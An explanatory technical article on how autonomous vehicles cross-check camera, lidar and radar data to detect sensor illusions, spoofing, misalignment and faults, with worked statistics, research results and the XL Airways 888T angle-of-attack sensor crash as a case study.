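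This check most easily catches a fake that lasts for only one frame, because a fake that persists soon has a history of its own. The researchers did not test persistent fakes, and they expect the check to fail if an attacker hides a real object consistently from the start. A child who runs out from behind a parked van also has no history in the lidar data, so a car that ignored every object without one would ignore the child. You et al. advise putting collision avoidance first when the check may be wrong.

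*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to cameras and also compares the cameras with each other. Its software receives current images from three cameras with overlapping views, along with their images from a twentieth of a second earlier. A neural network looks for inconsistencies between the cameras and between the two moments, then classifies the current images as normal or as affected by one of three attacks: blur caused by sound waves, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, or small digital changes that make detectors report objects that aren't there.

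In CARLA, the software classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, and at 0.16 milliseconds per sample it would be fast enough for a car. But its training data included thousands of examples of each attack. Two other methods, which looked for anything unusual without having learned the attacks, recognized the blur but none of the digitally altered images. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the software would detect attacks missing from its training data. Sahu and colleagues also assumed that the attackers did not know about the software, and they have not tested it on a real vehicle.

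AD² checks the images for signs of tampering. An ordinary poster leaves none because it doesn't interfere with the cameras, and all three can record it correctly from one moment to the next.

### Monitoring the detector

A detector can also miss an object that its sensor has recorded. A monitor that uses the same data might catch this error, because the data contain the necessary evidence. Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor, TRIM, looks for such errors in lidar detection. It analyses the detector's activations, the intermediate values that a neural network calculates between its input and output, rather than searching the point cloud for the missing object.

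There are too many of these values to process in full, so TRIM reduces each group to five statistics: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. A second neural network takes these statistics for four successive frames, which span 1.5 seconds, and estimates the probability that the detector has just missed something. Yatbaz and colleagues trained it on frames where they knew what the detector had missed, counting road users up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side.

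TRIM reached an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used only one frame. Both are better than guessing and far better than using the detector's confidence, but their practical value is modest. To catch 95 per cent of the frames with errors, TRIM raises false alarms in 75.9 per cent of the frames without any. In the test data, 918 of 6,019 frames contained an error. At this setting, TRIM would give about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones, so a car that slowed down for each alarm would be slowing down most of the time.

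A less sensitive setting catches half of the errors and lowers the false alarm rate to 23.9 per cent. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend TRIM as a lightweight additional signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism. An alarm also doesn't show which object is missing or where it is, so the car couldn't use it to avoid the object.

GhostBusters, AD² and the lidar check catch illusions that leave a trace in the sensor's own data, such as excessive brightness, a sudden appearance or a distorted image. TRIM catches missed objects when the detector's internal values are unusual. A well-printed poster beside the road leaves none of these traces. It comes into view gradually, as a real object would, and looks the same to every camera that faces it. Observing it for longer can even make the error worse, because tracking software often assigns higher confidence to objects it has followed for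 longer.

### Copies of the same sensor

Engineers often install several copies of a sensor so that one can replace or correct another. How much this helps depends on why the sensors fail. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading in one of every 1,000 hours. If two copies fail independently, both will be wrong in only one of every million hours. But if a tenth of the failures are common-cause failures, which affect both copies, both will be wrong in about one of every 10,000 hours, a hundred times as often.

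Duplicate cameras work well against faults such as a loose cable or a dead pixel, which usually affect one camera at a time. The cause of an illusion, however, is often in the scene. Every camera facing a misleading billboard, for example, receives light from it, so the cameras share nearly all such errors, and adding a second one hardly makes them rarer.

Medici and colleagues simulated a robot that calculates its distance *d* from a radio tower with the formula *r* = *s*/(1 + *d*²), where *s* is the tower's normal signal strength and *r* is the strength the robot measures. If *s* is 100, a reading of 10 means that the tower is 3 units away. But if the tower transmits at only 50, the robot gets the same reading at 2 units and wrongly calculates a distance of 3.

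Each reading places the robot on a circle around one tower. With three towers, the robot's position is the point where the three circles meet. If one tower changes its signal strength, the circles will generally no longer meet at one point, so no position in the robot's model fits all three readings. But if someone adjusts all three towers together, the circles can meet exactly at the wrong place, so agreement among the readings is no evidence that they are true.

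### Two frozen sensors and a working one

The crash of XL Airways Germany flight 888T illustrates the danger of shared errors. On 27 November 2008, the Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan, France, on a flight to check its systems before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand. It crashed into the Mediterranean, killing all seven people on board.

The aircraft had three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wings. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose much of their lift and the aircraft stalls. Each sensor has a small vane that turns with the airflow. According to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* by BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving in level flight at about 9,750 metres and stayed stuck for the rest of the flight.

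David and Sartorius (2011), both BEA investigators, describe the cause in *Hands across the sea*. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water got into the housings and froze during the flight. David and Sartorius call the positions of the two vanes identical, while the Flight Safety Foundation gives them as 4.2 and 3.7 degrees in its summary of BEA's final report. Either way, the sensors agreed closely. Their readings were also correct at first, because these were normal angles for cruising. They became false only when the aircraft slowed down, because the ice kept the vanes from moving.

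This happened when the crew tested the automatic protection against stalling. The captain let the speed drop and waited for the protection to take effect, but the two blocked sensors had disabled it. The third sensor still worked and triggered a stall warning close to the expected stall angle. The captain increased thrust and tried to lower the nose, but he lost control, and the recordings ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

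The security company Pen Test Partners reports that the closely related Airbus A321 compares its three angle-of-attack sensors and disregards one that deviates from the others. This protects against a single faulty sensor, but on flight 888T the sensor that deviated was the only one working.

A different kind of measurement could have exposed the error. Aircraft calculate airspeed from air pressure, which ice inside the vanes does not affect. During the test, the airspeed fell from 167 to 99 knots. At a constant angle of attack, lift is proportional to the square of airspeed, so the wings would have produced only about 35 per cent of their original lift at 99 knots. If the angle had stayed at 4 degrees, the aircraft would have been dropping rapidly; otherwise, the angle must have increased far beyond 4 degrees. Comparing airspeed, vertical motion and angle of attack would have revealed the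 contradiction, even though two of the three vanes agreed.

The frozen sensors caused the protection to fail, but other factors contributed to the accident and left the crew unable to recover. The pilots had no specific training for such check flights and carried out the test at about 1,200 metres, although the Airbus manual required at least 3,000. The automatic trim had also moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to a position that pushed the nose up, and the captain did not correct this by hand when the automatic system switched off.

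### Asking for a second kind of evidence

According to the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, two different sources of information must confirm an incoming ballistic missile before the United States launches a retaliatory strike. The military calls this rule "dual phenomenology" and relies mainly on infrared satellites and radar to meet it.

An infrared satellite detects the heat of a missile's exhaust, while radar detects the missile itself. Sunlight on a cloud might resemble hot exhaust in the satellite's data, but it would not produce a radar echo that moves like a missile. A second infrared satellite could be less helpful than radar because it might record the same bright cloud.

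The rule also appears in the procedures of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute has analysed the command's instruction on missile warning, Strategic Instruction 534-16. When satellites detect a possible missile, the command uses dual phenomenology to determine how serious the threat is. It also relies on stereo coverage, in which infrared sensors observe the same event from different positions. Two viewpoints can help locate a heat source, but radar can provide separate evidence that the source is a missile.

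However, confirmation takes time. A satellite can detect a missile's exhaust soon after launch, but a ground radar usually can't detect the missile until it rises above the radar's horizon.

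## Comparing measurements from different sensors

To cross-check a camera against a lidar, software has to convert both sensors' data to the same coordinates and the same moment. It then works out which detections belong to the same object and tests whether they agree. If only one sensor detects an object, the software also has to determine whether the other should have detected it. A mistake in any of these steps can make two correct sensors seem to contradict each other.

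### Calibration

A lidar measures positions in metres from itself, while a camera outputs pixels. To compare them, the software calculates where each lidar point should appear in the image. It first converts the point to the camera's coordinates:

(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = *R* · *p* + *t*

Here *p* is the position the lidar measured, and the rotation *R* and the shift *t* describe how the lidar sits relative to the camera. *X* is the distance to the right, *Y* the distance downwards and *Z* the distance ahead. The software then calculates the column *u* and the row *v* of the matching pixel:

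*u* = *f* · *X*/*Z* + *u*₀ and *v* = *f* · *Y*/*Z* + *v*₀

The focal length *f*, in pixels, sets the magnification, and (*u*₀, *v*₀) is the pixel where a point straight ahead appears. *Cal or No Cal?* (Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues, 2025) gives the same calculation as a single product of matrices.

Suppose *f* is 1,000 pixels and *u*₀ is 640. A lidar one metre behind the camera detects a point 31 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right. The point is 30 metres ahead of the camera, so it should appear in column 1,000 × 3/30 + 640 = 740.

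Calibration means finding the right values for *R*, *t*, *f*, *u*₀ and *v*₀. Engineers can do this in the factory, but temperature changes and vibration can move the sensors afterwards. If the camera turns by 0.5 degrees and the software keeps using the old *R*, every lidar point lands about 9 pixels from where it should. At 50 metres, this is 50 × tan 0.5° = 0.44 metres, almost the width of a pedestrian. An error in *t* matters mainly at close range. A shift of 5 centimetres moves a point by 10 pixels at 5 metres, but by only 1 pixel at 50 metres.

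Tahiraj and colleagues developed a monitor that checks only whether the calibration between camera and lidar is correct. One neural network processes the image and another the projected lidar points. They trained the two networks to give similar outputs for correctly aligned data and different outputs for data they had deliberately misaligned. A third network then classifies each pair of outputs as aligned or misaligned. Because the monitor does not calculate the size of the error, it needs less computing power than a full recalibration and can run while the car is driving.

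Correcting the error automatically is harder. In *Auditing Targetless Camera–LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use*, Ma and Yan (2026) tested a method that looks for jumps in the lidar's distance readings, such as at the side of a parked car, and adjusts *R* and *t* until these jumps line up with edges in the camera image. They added artificial errors to 27 recorded drives and let the method correct them from single images. The average rotation error rose from 1.25 to 6.24 degrees when the added errors were mild, and fell only from 7.52 to 7.34 degrees when they were severe.

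Ma and Yan tested one classical method, which matches edges in an image to jumps in distance. Leaves, road texture and shadows produce edges without a jump in distance, and the method often found a wrong setting that matched these edges better than the true setting did. Using 20 images at once reduced severe rotation errors by 2.52 degrees but increased the position error by 18 centimetres. Ma and Yan do not take the method's failure as evidence against methods based on machine learning.

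A mismatch between camera and lidar also doesn't show which of them has moved. *FlowCalib* (2026) warns that software that always adjusts the lidar data can make matters worse if the camera is at fault. It proposes checking the lidar alone, using the apparent motion of stationary objects. When a car drives straight ahead, a forward-facing lidar registers parked cars and walls as moving straight back. If the lidar has turned to one side, they also seem to drift sideways.

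### Timing

The two measurements also need to come from the same moment. If a lidar scan is 50 milliseconds older than the camera image, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 1.5 metres between the two.

A spinning lidar is harder to compare with a camera because it doesn't measure everything at once. At ten turns per second, it records the last points of a scan almost 100 milliseconds after the first. *CATS-V2V* (2025), a dataset for vehicles that share sensor data, therefore calculates an average time for the points on each object, pairs the object with the camera image closest to that time, and corrects the points for motion. Compared with matching timestamps, this raised the average overlap of the boxes around objects from 0.37 to 0.46, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The centres of the boxes were still about 50 pixels apart on average.

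The software that pairs images with lidar scans usually relies on timestamps. A common tool treats two messages as simultaneous if their timestamps differ by less than a set tolerance, such as 0.1 seconds, and does not check whether their contents fit together. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called DejaVu that exploits this missing check. The attacker gives old sensor data a new timestamp or disturbs the clocks in the car's network, so that the software pairs data from different moments.

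The researchers delayed data from two public collections and measured the effect on two detectors that merge camera and lidar data. They used mean average precision (mAP), a score up to 100 that rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it makes false detections. The table shows the scores for cars.

| Delay | MVXNet (KITTI data) | BEVFusion (nuScenes data) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 88.8 |
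| Camera, one frame | 84.1 | 82.2 |
| Lidar, one frame | 9.7 | 30.5 |
| Both, one frame | 9.7 | 9.6 |

Despite its score of 9.7, MVXNet may still have detected most of the cars but put them in the wrong place. The KITTI lidar takes about ten scans per second, so a car approaching at 10 metres per second moves 1 metre between scans. If the detector places a 4-metre-long car 1 metre from its true position, the predicted and true boxes overlap by only 60 per cent. KITTI's official threshold for cars is 70 per cent, so this detection would count as false. On the road, a 1-metre error can be harmless or serious, depending on where the car is.

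In the BEVFusion results, delaying the lidar by five frames lowered the score no more than delaying it by one, even though the data were much older.

A third system, which tracks cars over time, depended more on the camera. An earlier version of the DejaVu paper gives the system's tracking accuracy as 82.1 without a delay and 22.1 when the camera lagged by three frames. When both sensors lagged by three frames, accuracy was 81.3. Measurements from two equally delayed sensors still match, so comparing them does not reveal the delay, even though the car is reacting to an outdated scene.

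Shahriar and colleagues also fed delayed lidar data to Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulator. In one run, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. The researchers did not test the attack on a real vehicle. An attacker would need access to the car's internal network and detailed knowledge of its design.

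One defence against delays between camera and lidar data is a monitor that compares the contents of the data instead of the timestamps. It calculates how similar each of the last three camera images is to each of the last three lidar scans, and raises an alarm if the pattern of similarities is unusual. For constant delays, the monitor's AUROC was 0.97 on KITTI and 0.99 on nuScenes. For delays that varied at random, it was 0.92 and 0.88, because some pairs of images and scans still matched by chance.

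Accidental misalignment affects some systems much more than others. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) applied ten kinds of disturbance to five detectors that merge camera and lidar data, and reported that robustness depended on both the disturbance and how the detector combined the sensor data. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022), the TransFusion detector lost less than one percentage point on average when the sensors were slightly out of position, but its performance fell faster than the other detectors' as more lidar frames got stuck.

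### Matching objects

Once the data are aligned, the software has to match camera objects to groups of lidar points. One way is to draw a box around each object in the image, project the lidar's box into the same image and measure how much they overlap. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes 100 pixels square, one shifted 20 pixels to the right of the other, share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67.

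Small calibration errors matter most for small boxes. With the camera from the earlier example, a pedestrian half a metre wide fills 10 columns of the image at 50 metres. The 0.5-degree rotation error moves the lidar's box by almost 9 columns, which reduces the IoU from 1 to 0.07. For a car 1.8 metres wide at the same distance, the IoU would still be 0.61. If the software requires an IoU of at least 0.5, it matches the car but not the pedestrian. It then records one pedestrian that only the camera detected and another that only the lidar detected, although both sensors correctly detected the same person.

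Another way is to place the detections from both sensors on a map of the surroundings and match them by how close together they are. Suppose the camera places two cyclists at 20 and 23 metres, and the lidar detects two clusters at 22 and 25 metres. If the software matches the closest pair first, it pairs 23 with 22 and is left with 20 and 25, for a total difference of 6 metres. Matching 20 with 22 and 23 with 25 reduces the total to 4 metres. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such problems, finds the combination with the smallest total.

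The matching method affects which illusions the software can recognize. In the earlier example, a small poster of a car hangs 10 metres away, and the camera software takes it for a real car at 30 metres. The poster's lidar points overlap it in the camera image, so matching by overlap pairs the camera and lidar detections, and the software can compare their distances. If the software matches by position and rejects pairs more than, say, 5 metres apart, it treats them as two objects. The contradiction then appears only as a missing detection, which is harder to interpret.

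### Testing whether two distances agree

Even two correct sensors rarely give exactly the same distance. The test therefore compares the difference between the readings with the errors that each sensor normally makes:

*d*² = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)² / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)

Here *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the two readings, and *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are their standard deviations, the sizes of their typical errors. Their squares, the variances, are added because both sensors contribute to the difference. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, *d*² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Two correct readings of the same object then give a value above 6.63 in 1 per cent of cases. Software that uses this 99 per cent threshold reports a contradiction when *d*² exceeds it.

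For the poster, suppose the camera estimates 30 metres with a standard deviation of 3 metres, and the lidar measures 10 metres with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres. This gives (30 − 10)² / (3² + 0.05²) ≈ 44, far above the threshold.

A larger poster further away would pass the test. If it is 1.25 metres high and hangs 25 metres from the camera, it fills the same angle as before, so the camera's estimate is still 30 metres, but *d*² is only 2.8. With these standard deviations, any lidar reading within 7.7 metres of the camera's estimate passes, which here means any reading between 22.3 and 37.7 metres. Comparing distances cannot expose a life-size picture, because the camera estimates its distance correctly. The software would have to use other evidence, such as the flat shape of the point cloud.

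Driving closer does not necessarily help. After 5 metres, the larger poster is 20 metres away and the camera's estimate is 24 metres. If the camera's standard deviation is always a tenth of its estimate, the standard deviation has fallen to 2.4 metres and *d*² is still 2.8.

A lower threshold would make the blind zone smaller but cause more false alarms. If a car compares 20 objects ten times per second, a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce two false alarms every second. Reducing the rate to one in a million, or about one false alarm every 83 minutes, requires raising the threshold to 23.9, which widens the blind zone to 14.7 metres on either side. The small poster would still fail the test, with a value of 44.

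Requiring several contradictions in a row also reduces false alarms, but it works best if the errors change randomly from one image to the next. Camera errors often persist across images. For example, software that assumes cars are 1.5 metres high will underestimate the distance to a tall van in every image. The standard deviations also have to be realistic. If the developers had set the camera's standard deviation to 10 metres, the small poster would have passed with a value of 4.

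The same test can combine several measurements. Suppose the camera and lidar estimates differ by 7 metres in distance, with the standard deviations above, and by 0.7 metres sideways, with a combined standard deviation of 0.3 metres. Each difference gives a value of 5.4 and passes on its own. If the errors are independent, the values can be added, and their total of 10.9 exceeds the 99 per cent threshold of 9.21 for two measurements. If the errors are correlated, engineers use a matrix version of the formula, which gives the squared Mahalanobis distance.

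### When a sensor detects nothing

If the camera reports a car and the lidar doesn't, there is no second distance to put into the formula. The missing detection contradicts the camera only if the lidar should have detected the car.

A lidar can be expected to detect a car only if the car is within its field of view and range. Calculating how many points an object should return makes the expectation more precise. For example, if a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, a pedestrian 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall returns about 14 points at 50 metres. At 100 metres, the pedestrian returns only three or four points, and a detector may well miss them.

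An object in between may also block the lidar's view. Sensors sit in different places on a vehicle, so a lidar on the roof may detect a person behind a parked car whom a radar in the bumper cannot. The lidar's own data help here, because the software can look at the points in the direction of the reported object:

- **Points from further away** show that the laser passed through the place where the object should be. For the billboard from the first example, the camera software reports a truck at 40 metres, but the lidar returns points from the billboard at 80 metres. This is strong evidence against the truck.
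- **Points from closer by** may mean that something hides the object. The small poster produces such points, since it hangs at 10 metres and the supposed car is at 30. Software that checks only the lidar's view would excuse the missing car as hidden. But whatever blocks the lidar there should also block a camera next to it, so the camera could not have recorded a car behind it.
- **No points at all** are ambiguous. The laser may have gone into open sky, or it may have hit a black car that returned too little light.

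The software can express these considerations as a probability. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 per cent of the cars a camera reports are real, and that the lidar reports nothing in 99 per cent of cases where there is no car. If the lidar detects 98 per cent of real cars at 30 metres, a missing detection there lowers the probability that the car is real from 95 to 28 per cent. If it detects only 30 per cent of real cars at 150 metres, a missing detection there lowers the probability only to 93 per cent. Software should therefore not treat every missing detection alike. This calculation assumes that the camera and lidar make their errors independently.

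### Conflict between belief functions

Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes lidar evidence against a car from a lack of lidar information, which an ordinary probability cannot easily do. For each sensor, the theory divides a total weight of 1 among the possible answers and can assign some of it to "unknown".

Suppose the camera assigns 0.8 to "car" and 0.2 to "unknown". The lidar, whose laser passed through the place in question, assigns 0.9 to "no car" and 0.1 to "unknown". The software multiplies each of the camera's weights by each of the lidar's:

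| | Lidar: no car (0.9) | Lidar: unknown (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Camera: car (0.8)** | Conflict: 0.72 | Car: 0.08 |
| **Camera: unknown (0.2)** | No car: 0.18 | Unknown: 0.02 |

The conflict, usually written *K*, is the total weight of the pairs of hypotheses that cannot both be true. Here it is 0.72, and the software can raise an alarm if *K* exceeds a set limit. In thick fog, the lidar might assign only 0.1 to "no car" and 0.9 to "unknown". *K* would then be 0.08, so the lidar's failure to detect a car would not trigger an alarm.

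Dempster's rule combines the reports by discarding the conflict and scaling up the rest to add up to 1. In the example, "no car" gets 0.64, "car" 0.29 and "unknown" 0.07. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out that this can give absurd results. Suppose one sensor assigns 0.99 to "car" and 0.01 to "cyclist", while another assigns 0.99 to "pedestrian" and 0.01 to "cyclist". The rule gives "cyclist" a weight of 1 because it is the only option to which both sensors assign any weight, even though each assigns it only 0.01. The value of *K*, 0.9999, would have been a clear warning, but the combined result no longer includes it.

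*K* is also an imperfect measure of disagreement. If two sensors both assign 0.5 to "car" and 0.5 to "no car", *K* is 0.5 even though their reports are identical. Developers therefore need to account for the sensors' usual uncertainty when choosing the limit. They also have to choose the weights, because the theory includes no method for deriving them from an image or a point cloud.

### One cause or two

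People face a similar problem when they combine sight and hearing. A ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet because its mouth moves at the same time. If the puppet were on the other side of the room, the illusion would disappear. *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (Körding, Beierholm and colleagues, 2007) proposes a model of how people decide whether a sight and a sound come from the same source.

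The model compares two explanations. Either one event caused both signals, or two separate events did. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of a common cause:

*P* = *p* · *L*₁ / (*p* · *L*₁ + (1 − *p*) · *L*₂)

The prior *p* is the probability of a common cause before the person compares the positions. *L*₁ measures how well one event would explain the two perceived positions, given the normal errors of sight and hearing, and *L*₂ does the same for two events. The further apart the signals seem, the smaller *L*₁ becomes relative to *L*₂. The model estimates each position twice, once for each explanation, and averages the two estimates, weighting each by the probability of its explanation.

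To test the model, the researchers analysed 19 people's reports of where they saw brief flashes and heard brief noises, which came from five positions up to 10 degrees to the left or right. With four adjustable values, the model accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in the average responses. A model that always merged the two signals accounted for much less of the variation in how strongly the flash shifted the perceived position of the sound (56 per cent). The researchers' model also predicted fairly well how often people in another experiment reported a common cause. A later review, *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, describes the same pattern in other studies, with people shifting gradually from merging the signals to separating them.

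The same calculation works for a camera and a lidar. Suppose both report something in the same direction, and the software starts with a 90 per cent probability that they have detected the same object. If there are two objects, each could be anywhere within 100 metres. The table compares the model with the chi-square test for a camera estimate of 30 metres and the same standard deviations as before.

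| Lidar reading | *d*² | Result at the 99% threshold | Probability of one object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 2.8 | Pass | 97% |
| 20 m | 11.1 | Contradiction | 32% |
| 10 m | 44.4 | Contradiction | Under 0.001% |

At 20 metres, the chi-square test indicates a contradiction, while the model still gives a probability of about a third that both reports concern the same object. This probability lets the software react gradually, and *p* lets it take the surroundings into account. On an empty road, for instance, two reports in the same direction are more likely to concern the same object than in a crowd. But the result depends on *p*, a prior that someone has to estimate. Like the test, the model also fails to detect the larger poster, for which the probability it gives to a single object rises from 90 to 97 per cent.

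The original model also assumes that each signal is correct apart from random error, so a low probability of a common cause means that there are two objects. In the poster example, the camera software has misjudged a single object. For driving, engineers would have to add a third explanation, in which both sensors detect the same object but an illusion makes one of the measurements wrong.

### Checking one detector with another

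Developers can also train a neural network to judge whether two detectors' reports are consistent. *VaLID* (Vats, Nizam and Davis, 2024) uses camera detections to check the cars that a lidar detector reports. For each lidar box, it looks for a camera box with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. A small neural network receives both boxes, their overlap and the two detectors' confidence scores, and estimates the probability that the lidar detection is correct. If there is no matching camera box, the network receives zeros instead. Training penalized rejecting a real car ten times as heavily as accepting a false one.

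On KITTI data, VaLID removed an average of 63.9 per cent of the false detections. It worked about as well with general-purpose camera detectors as with one trained on KITTI, even though the general-purpose ones were worse at finding cars on their own. This suggests that a detector can be useful for checking another even if it isn't accurate enough to replace it.

*Cross-modal verification for 3D object detection* (Zhang, Rogozan and Bensrhair, 2021) describes a method that avoids the matching step. The software projects each lidar box into the camera image, crops that area and uses a neural network to classify it as a road user or background. If the result is background, the software deletes the lidar detection. The paper reports that this removes more than half of the false detections, but its detailed results show reductions of 45 to 66 per cent for pedestrians and cyclists and only 24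 to 46 per cent for cars, depending on the lidar detector.

The table shows some results from both papers. The VaLID figures come from KITTI's hardest category, which includes distant and partly hidden cars.

| Lidar detector and check | Objects | False detections | Correct detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN, VaLID with YOLO-NAS | Cars | 3,620 → 965 | 5,364 → 5,278 |
| TED, VaLID with MonoDETR | Cars | 1,848 → 599 | 5,425 → 5,210 |
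| SECOND, image classifier | Cars | 6,999 → 3,788 | 6,611 → 6,546 |
| SECOND, image classifier | Pedestrians | 3,363 → 1,549 | 1,220 → 1,146 |
| SECOND, image classifier | Cyclists | 2,158 → 795 | 456 → 422 |

Some of these false detections were real cars in slightly misplaced boxes rather than phantoms, because both papers count a car as correctly detected only if the lidar box overlaps the true box by at least 70 per cent. VaLID's network also receives the lidar detector's confidence score, so some of the improvement may come from rejecting low-confidence detections without using the camera.

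Every check in the table also deleted some real road users. The image classifier deleted 34 of the 456 cyclists that SECOND had found, or about 7 per cent. Neither method can add an object that the lidar detector missed. The KITTI recordings come from daytime drives, when cameras work well. At night or in glare, the camera might show nothing where a pedestrian is standing, and a check that treats this as evidence against the lidar could delete the pedestrian.

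## Deciding which sensor to believe and what to do

If a car's camera detects a pedestrian and its radar does not, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone does not show which. The camera software may have mistaken a poster for a person, or the radar may have missed a real person because the echo was weak. The car should drive on in the first case and brake in the second, and it may have only a second or two to decide.

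### The "both" rule and the "either" rule

In an invented example, a camera detects 98 per cent of the obstacles in the car's lane and produces a false detection in 0.1 per cent of checks on an empty lane. A radar detects 95 per cent and produces a false detection in 1 per cent of such checks. The two sensors err independently.

Under the "both" rule, the car accepts an obstacle only if both sensors detect it. Both detect 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1 per cent of real obstacles, so the car misses 6.9 per cent. But both give a false detection in only 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.001 per cent of checks.

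Under the "either" rule, the car accepts a detection from just one sensor. It misses an obstacle only if both sensors miss it, which happens in 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1 per cent of cases. However, it also accepts a false detection from either sensor, which happens in about 1.1 per cent of checks.

The table shows what this means for 1,000 checks with an obstacle in the lane and a million without.

| Rule | Obstacles missed (of 1,000) | Phantoms (in 1,000,000 empty checks) |
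|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 20 | 1,000 |
| Radar alone | 50 | 10,000 |
| Both must detect it | 69 | 10 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 10,990 |

Compared with the camera alone, the "both" rule removes 99 per cent of the phantoms but more than triples the number of missed obstacles. The "either" rule reduces missed obstacles from 20 to one but produces eleven times as many phantoms. Adding the radar therefore reduces one kind of error and increases the other, and the developers decide which to reduce when they choose the rule.

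Neither rule would be acceptable with these figures. At ten checks per second, the "either" rule would produce a phantom about every nine seconds on an empty road, while the "both" rule would miss one obstacle in 14. The image classifier by Zhang, Rogozan and Bensrhair, which deletes lidar detections that the camera does not support, follows the "both" rule, so it deleted some real cyclists along with the phantoms.

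### Weighing the evidence

The two rules treat a camera detection and a radar detection as equally good evidence, although this camera produces only a tenth as many false detections as the radar. Bayes' rule takes the difference into account. The calculation is easiest with odds, which give the number of cases with an obstacle for each case without one:

new odds = old odds × (probability of this result with an obstacle) / (probability of this result without one)

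Suppose there is one check with an obstacle for every 1,000 without, so the odds of an obstacle start at 1 to 1,000. A camera detection multiplies them by 0.98/0.001 = 980, which gives odds of 0.98 to 1, or a probability of about 50 per cent. The probability is this low, even with such a good camera, because obstacles are so rare in this example that false detections are about as numerous as correct ones.

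If the radar also detects the obstacle, the odds that it is real rise by a factor of 0.95/0.01 = 95, and the probability reaches about 99 per cent. If the radar detects nothing, the factor is 0.05/0.99, or about 0.05, and the probability falls to about 5 per cent.

| Camera | Radar | Probability of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Detects it | Detects it | 98.9% |
| Detects it | Nothing | 4.7% |
| Nothing | Detects it | 0.2% |
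| Nothing | Nothing | 0.0001% |

The two kinds of disagreement differ by a factor of about 25, so it matters which sensor made the detection. The starting odds matter too. On a crowded street with one obstacle for every ten empty checks, the probability that an obstacle is present after a camera detection without radar confirmation would be 83 per cent instead of 5.

To turn a probability into a decision, developers also have to compare the costs of the two errors. Suppose that hitting an obstacle is *R* times as bad as braking for nothing, and that braking always prevents the collision. The car should then brake whenever the odds of an obstacle exceed 1/*R*. With starting odds of 1 to 1,000, this leads to three different rules:

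- **If *R* is below about 20**, the car should brake only when both sensors detect an obstacle.
- **If *R* is between about 20 and 526**, a camera detection is enough, but a radar detection alone is not.
- **If *R* is above 526**, a detection by either sensor is enough.

The "both" and "either" rules are therefore special cases of the same calculation, each suited to a different view of how much harm each kind of error does. Most people would accept far more than 526 needless stops to save a pedestrian's life, which favours the "either" rule. But needless braking can itself cause a crash, so *R* is smaller than it appears. The calculation also overstates the value of agreement if one cause can fool both sensors.

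### Two out of three

With a third sensor, the car can decide by majority vote. Suppose it also has a lidar that detects 97 per cent of obstacles and produces false detections in 0.5 per cent of checks. If the car accepts an obstacle when at least two of the three sensors detect it, it misses about 3 of 1,000 obstacles and produces 65 false detections in a million empty checks. The camera, the best single sensor, misses 20 obstacles and produces 1,000 false detections. Unlike the rules for two sensors, the vote reduces both kinds of error.

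A simple vote gives every sensor the same weight, even in conditions that favour one of them. In fog, the camera and lidar may both miss a car and outvote the radar. Bayes' rule can adjust for this if the software has information about the fog. If only the radar detects an obstacle in clear weather, the probability that one is there is just 0.006 per cent, again starting from odds of 1 to 1,000. If fog reduces the camera's detection rate to 30 per cent and the lidar's to 20 per cent, the same three results give a probability of about 5 per cent.

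### How many faulty sensors a comparison can identify

Detecting a fault takes fewer sensors than identifying which sensor is faulty. One working sensor is enough to detect a fault, because it will disagree with the faulty ones. To identify the faulty sensors reliably, most of the sensors must be working. Otherwise, faulty sensors that happen to agree could be mistaken for the working ones.

| Sensors | Faulty sensors a comparison can detect | Faulty sensors it can identify |
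|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

These numbers apply when all the sensors measure the same thing, the software compares every pair, and a working sensor always disagrees with a faulty one.

*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) generalizes the last column, using results from research on computers with several processors. To identify up to *t* faulty units in every case, a system needs at least 2*t* + 1 units. At least *t* other units must test each one, and the tests must be spread widely enough across the system. The largest *t* that meets these conditions is the system's diagnosability.

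One of their examples shows that the number of units alone doesn't determine how many faults can be identified. Five units stand in a ring, and each tests only the next one. Suppose unit 5 reports a fault in unit 1, unit 2 reports a fault in unit 3, and the other tests find nothing. Units 1 and 3 may be faulty, or units 1 and 2 may be, in which case unit 2's report about unit 3 is unreliable. Five units could identify two faults if each tested all the others, but this ring can identify only one.

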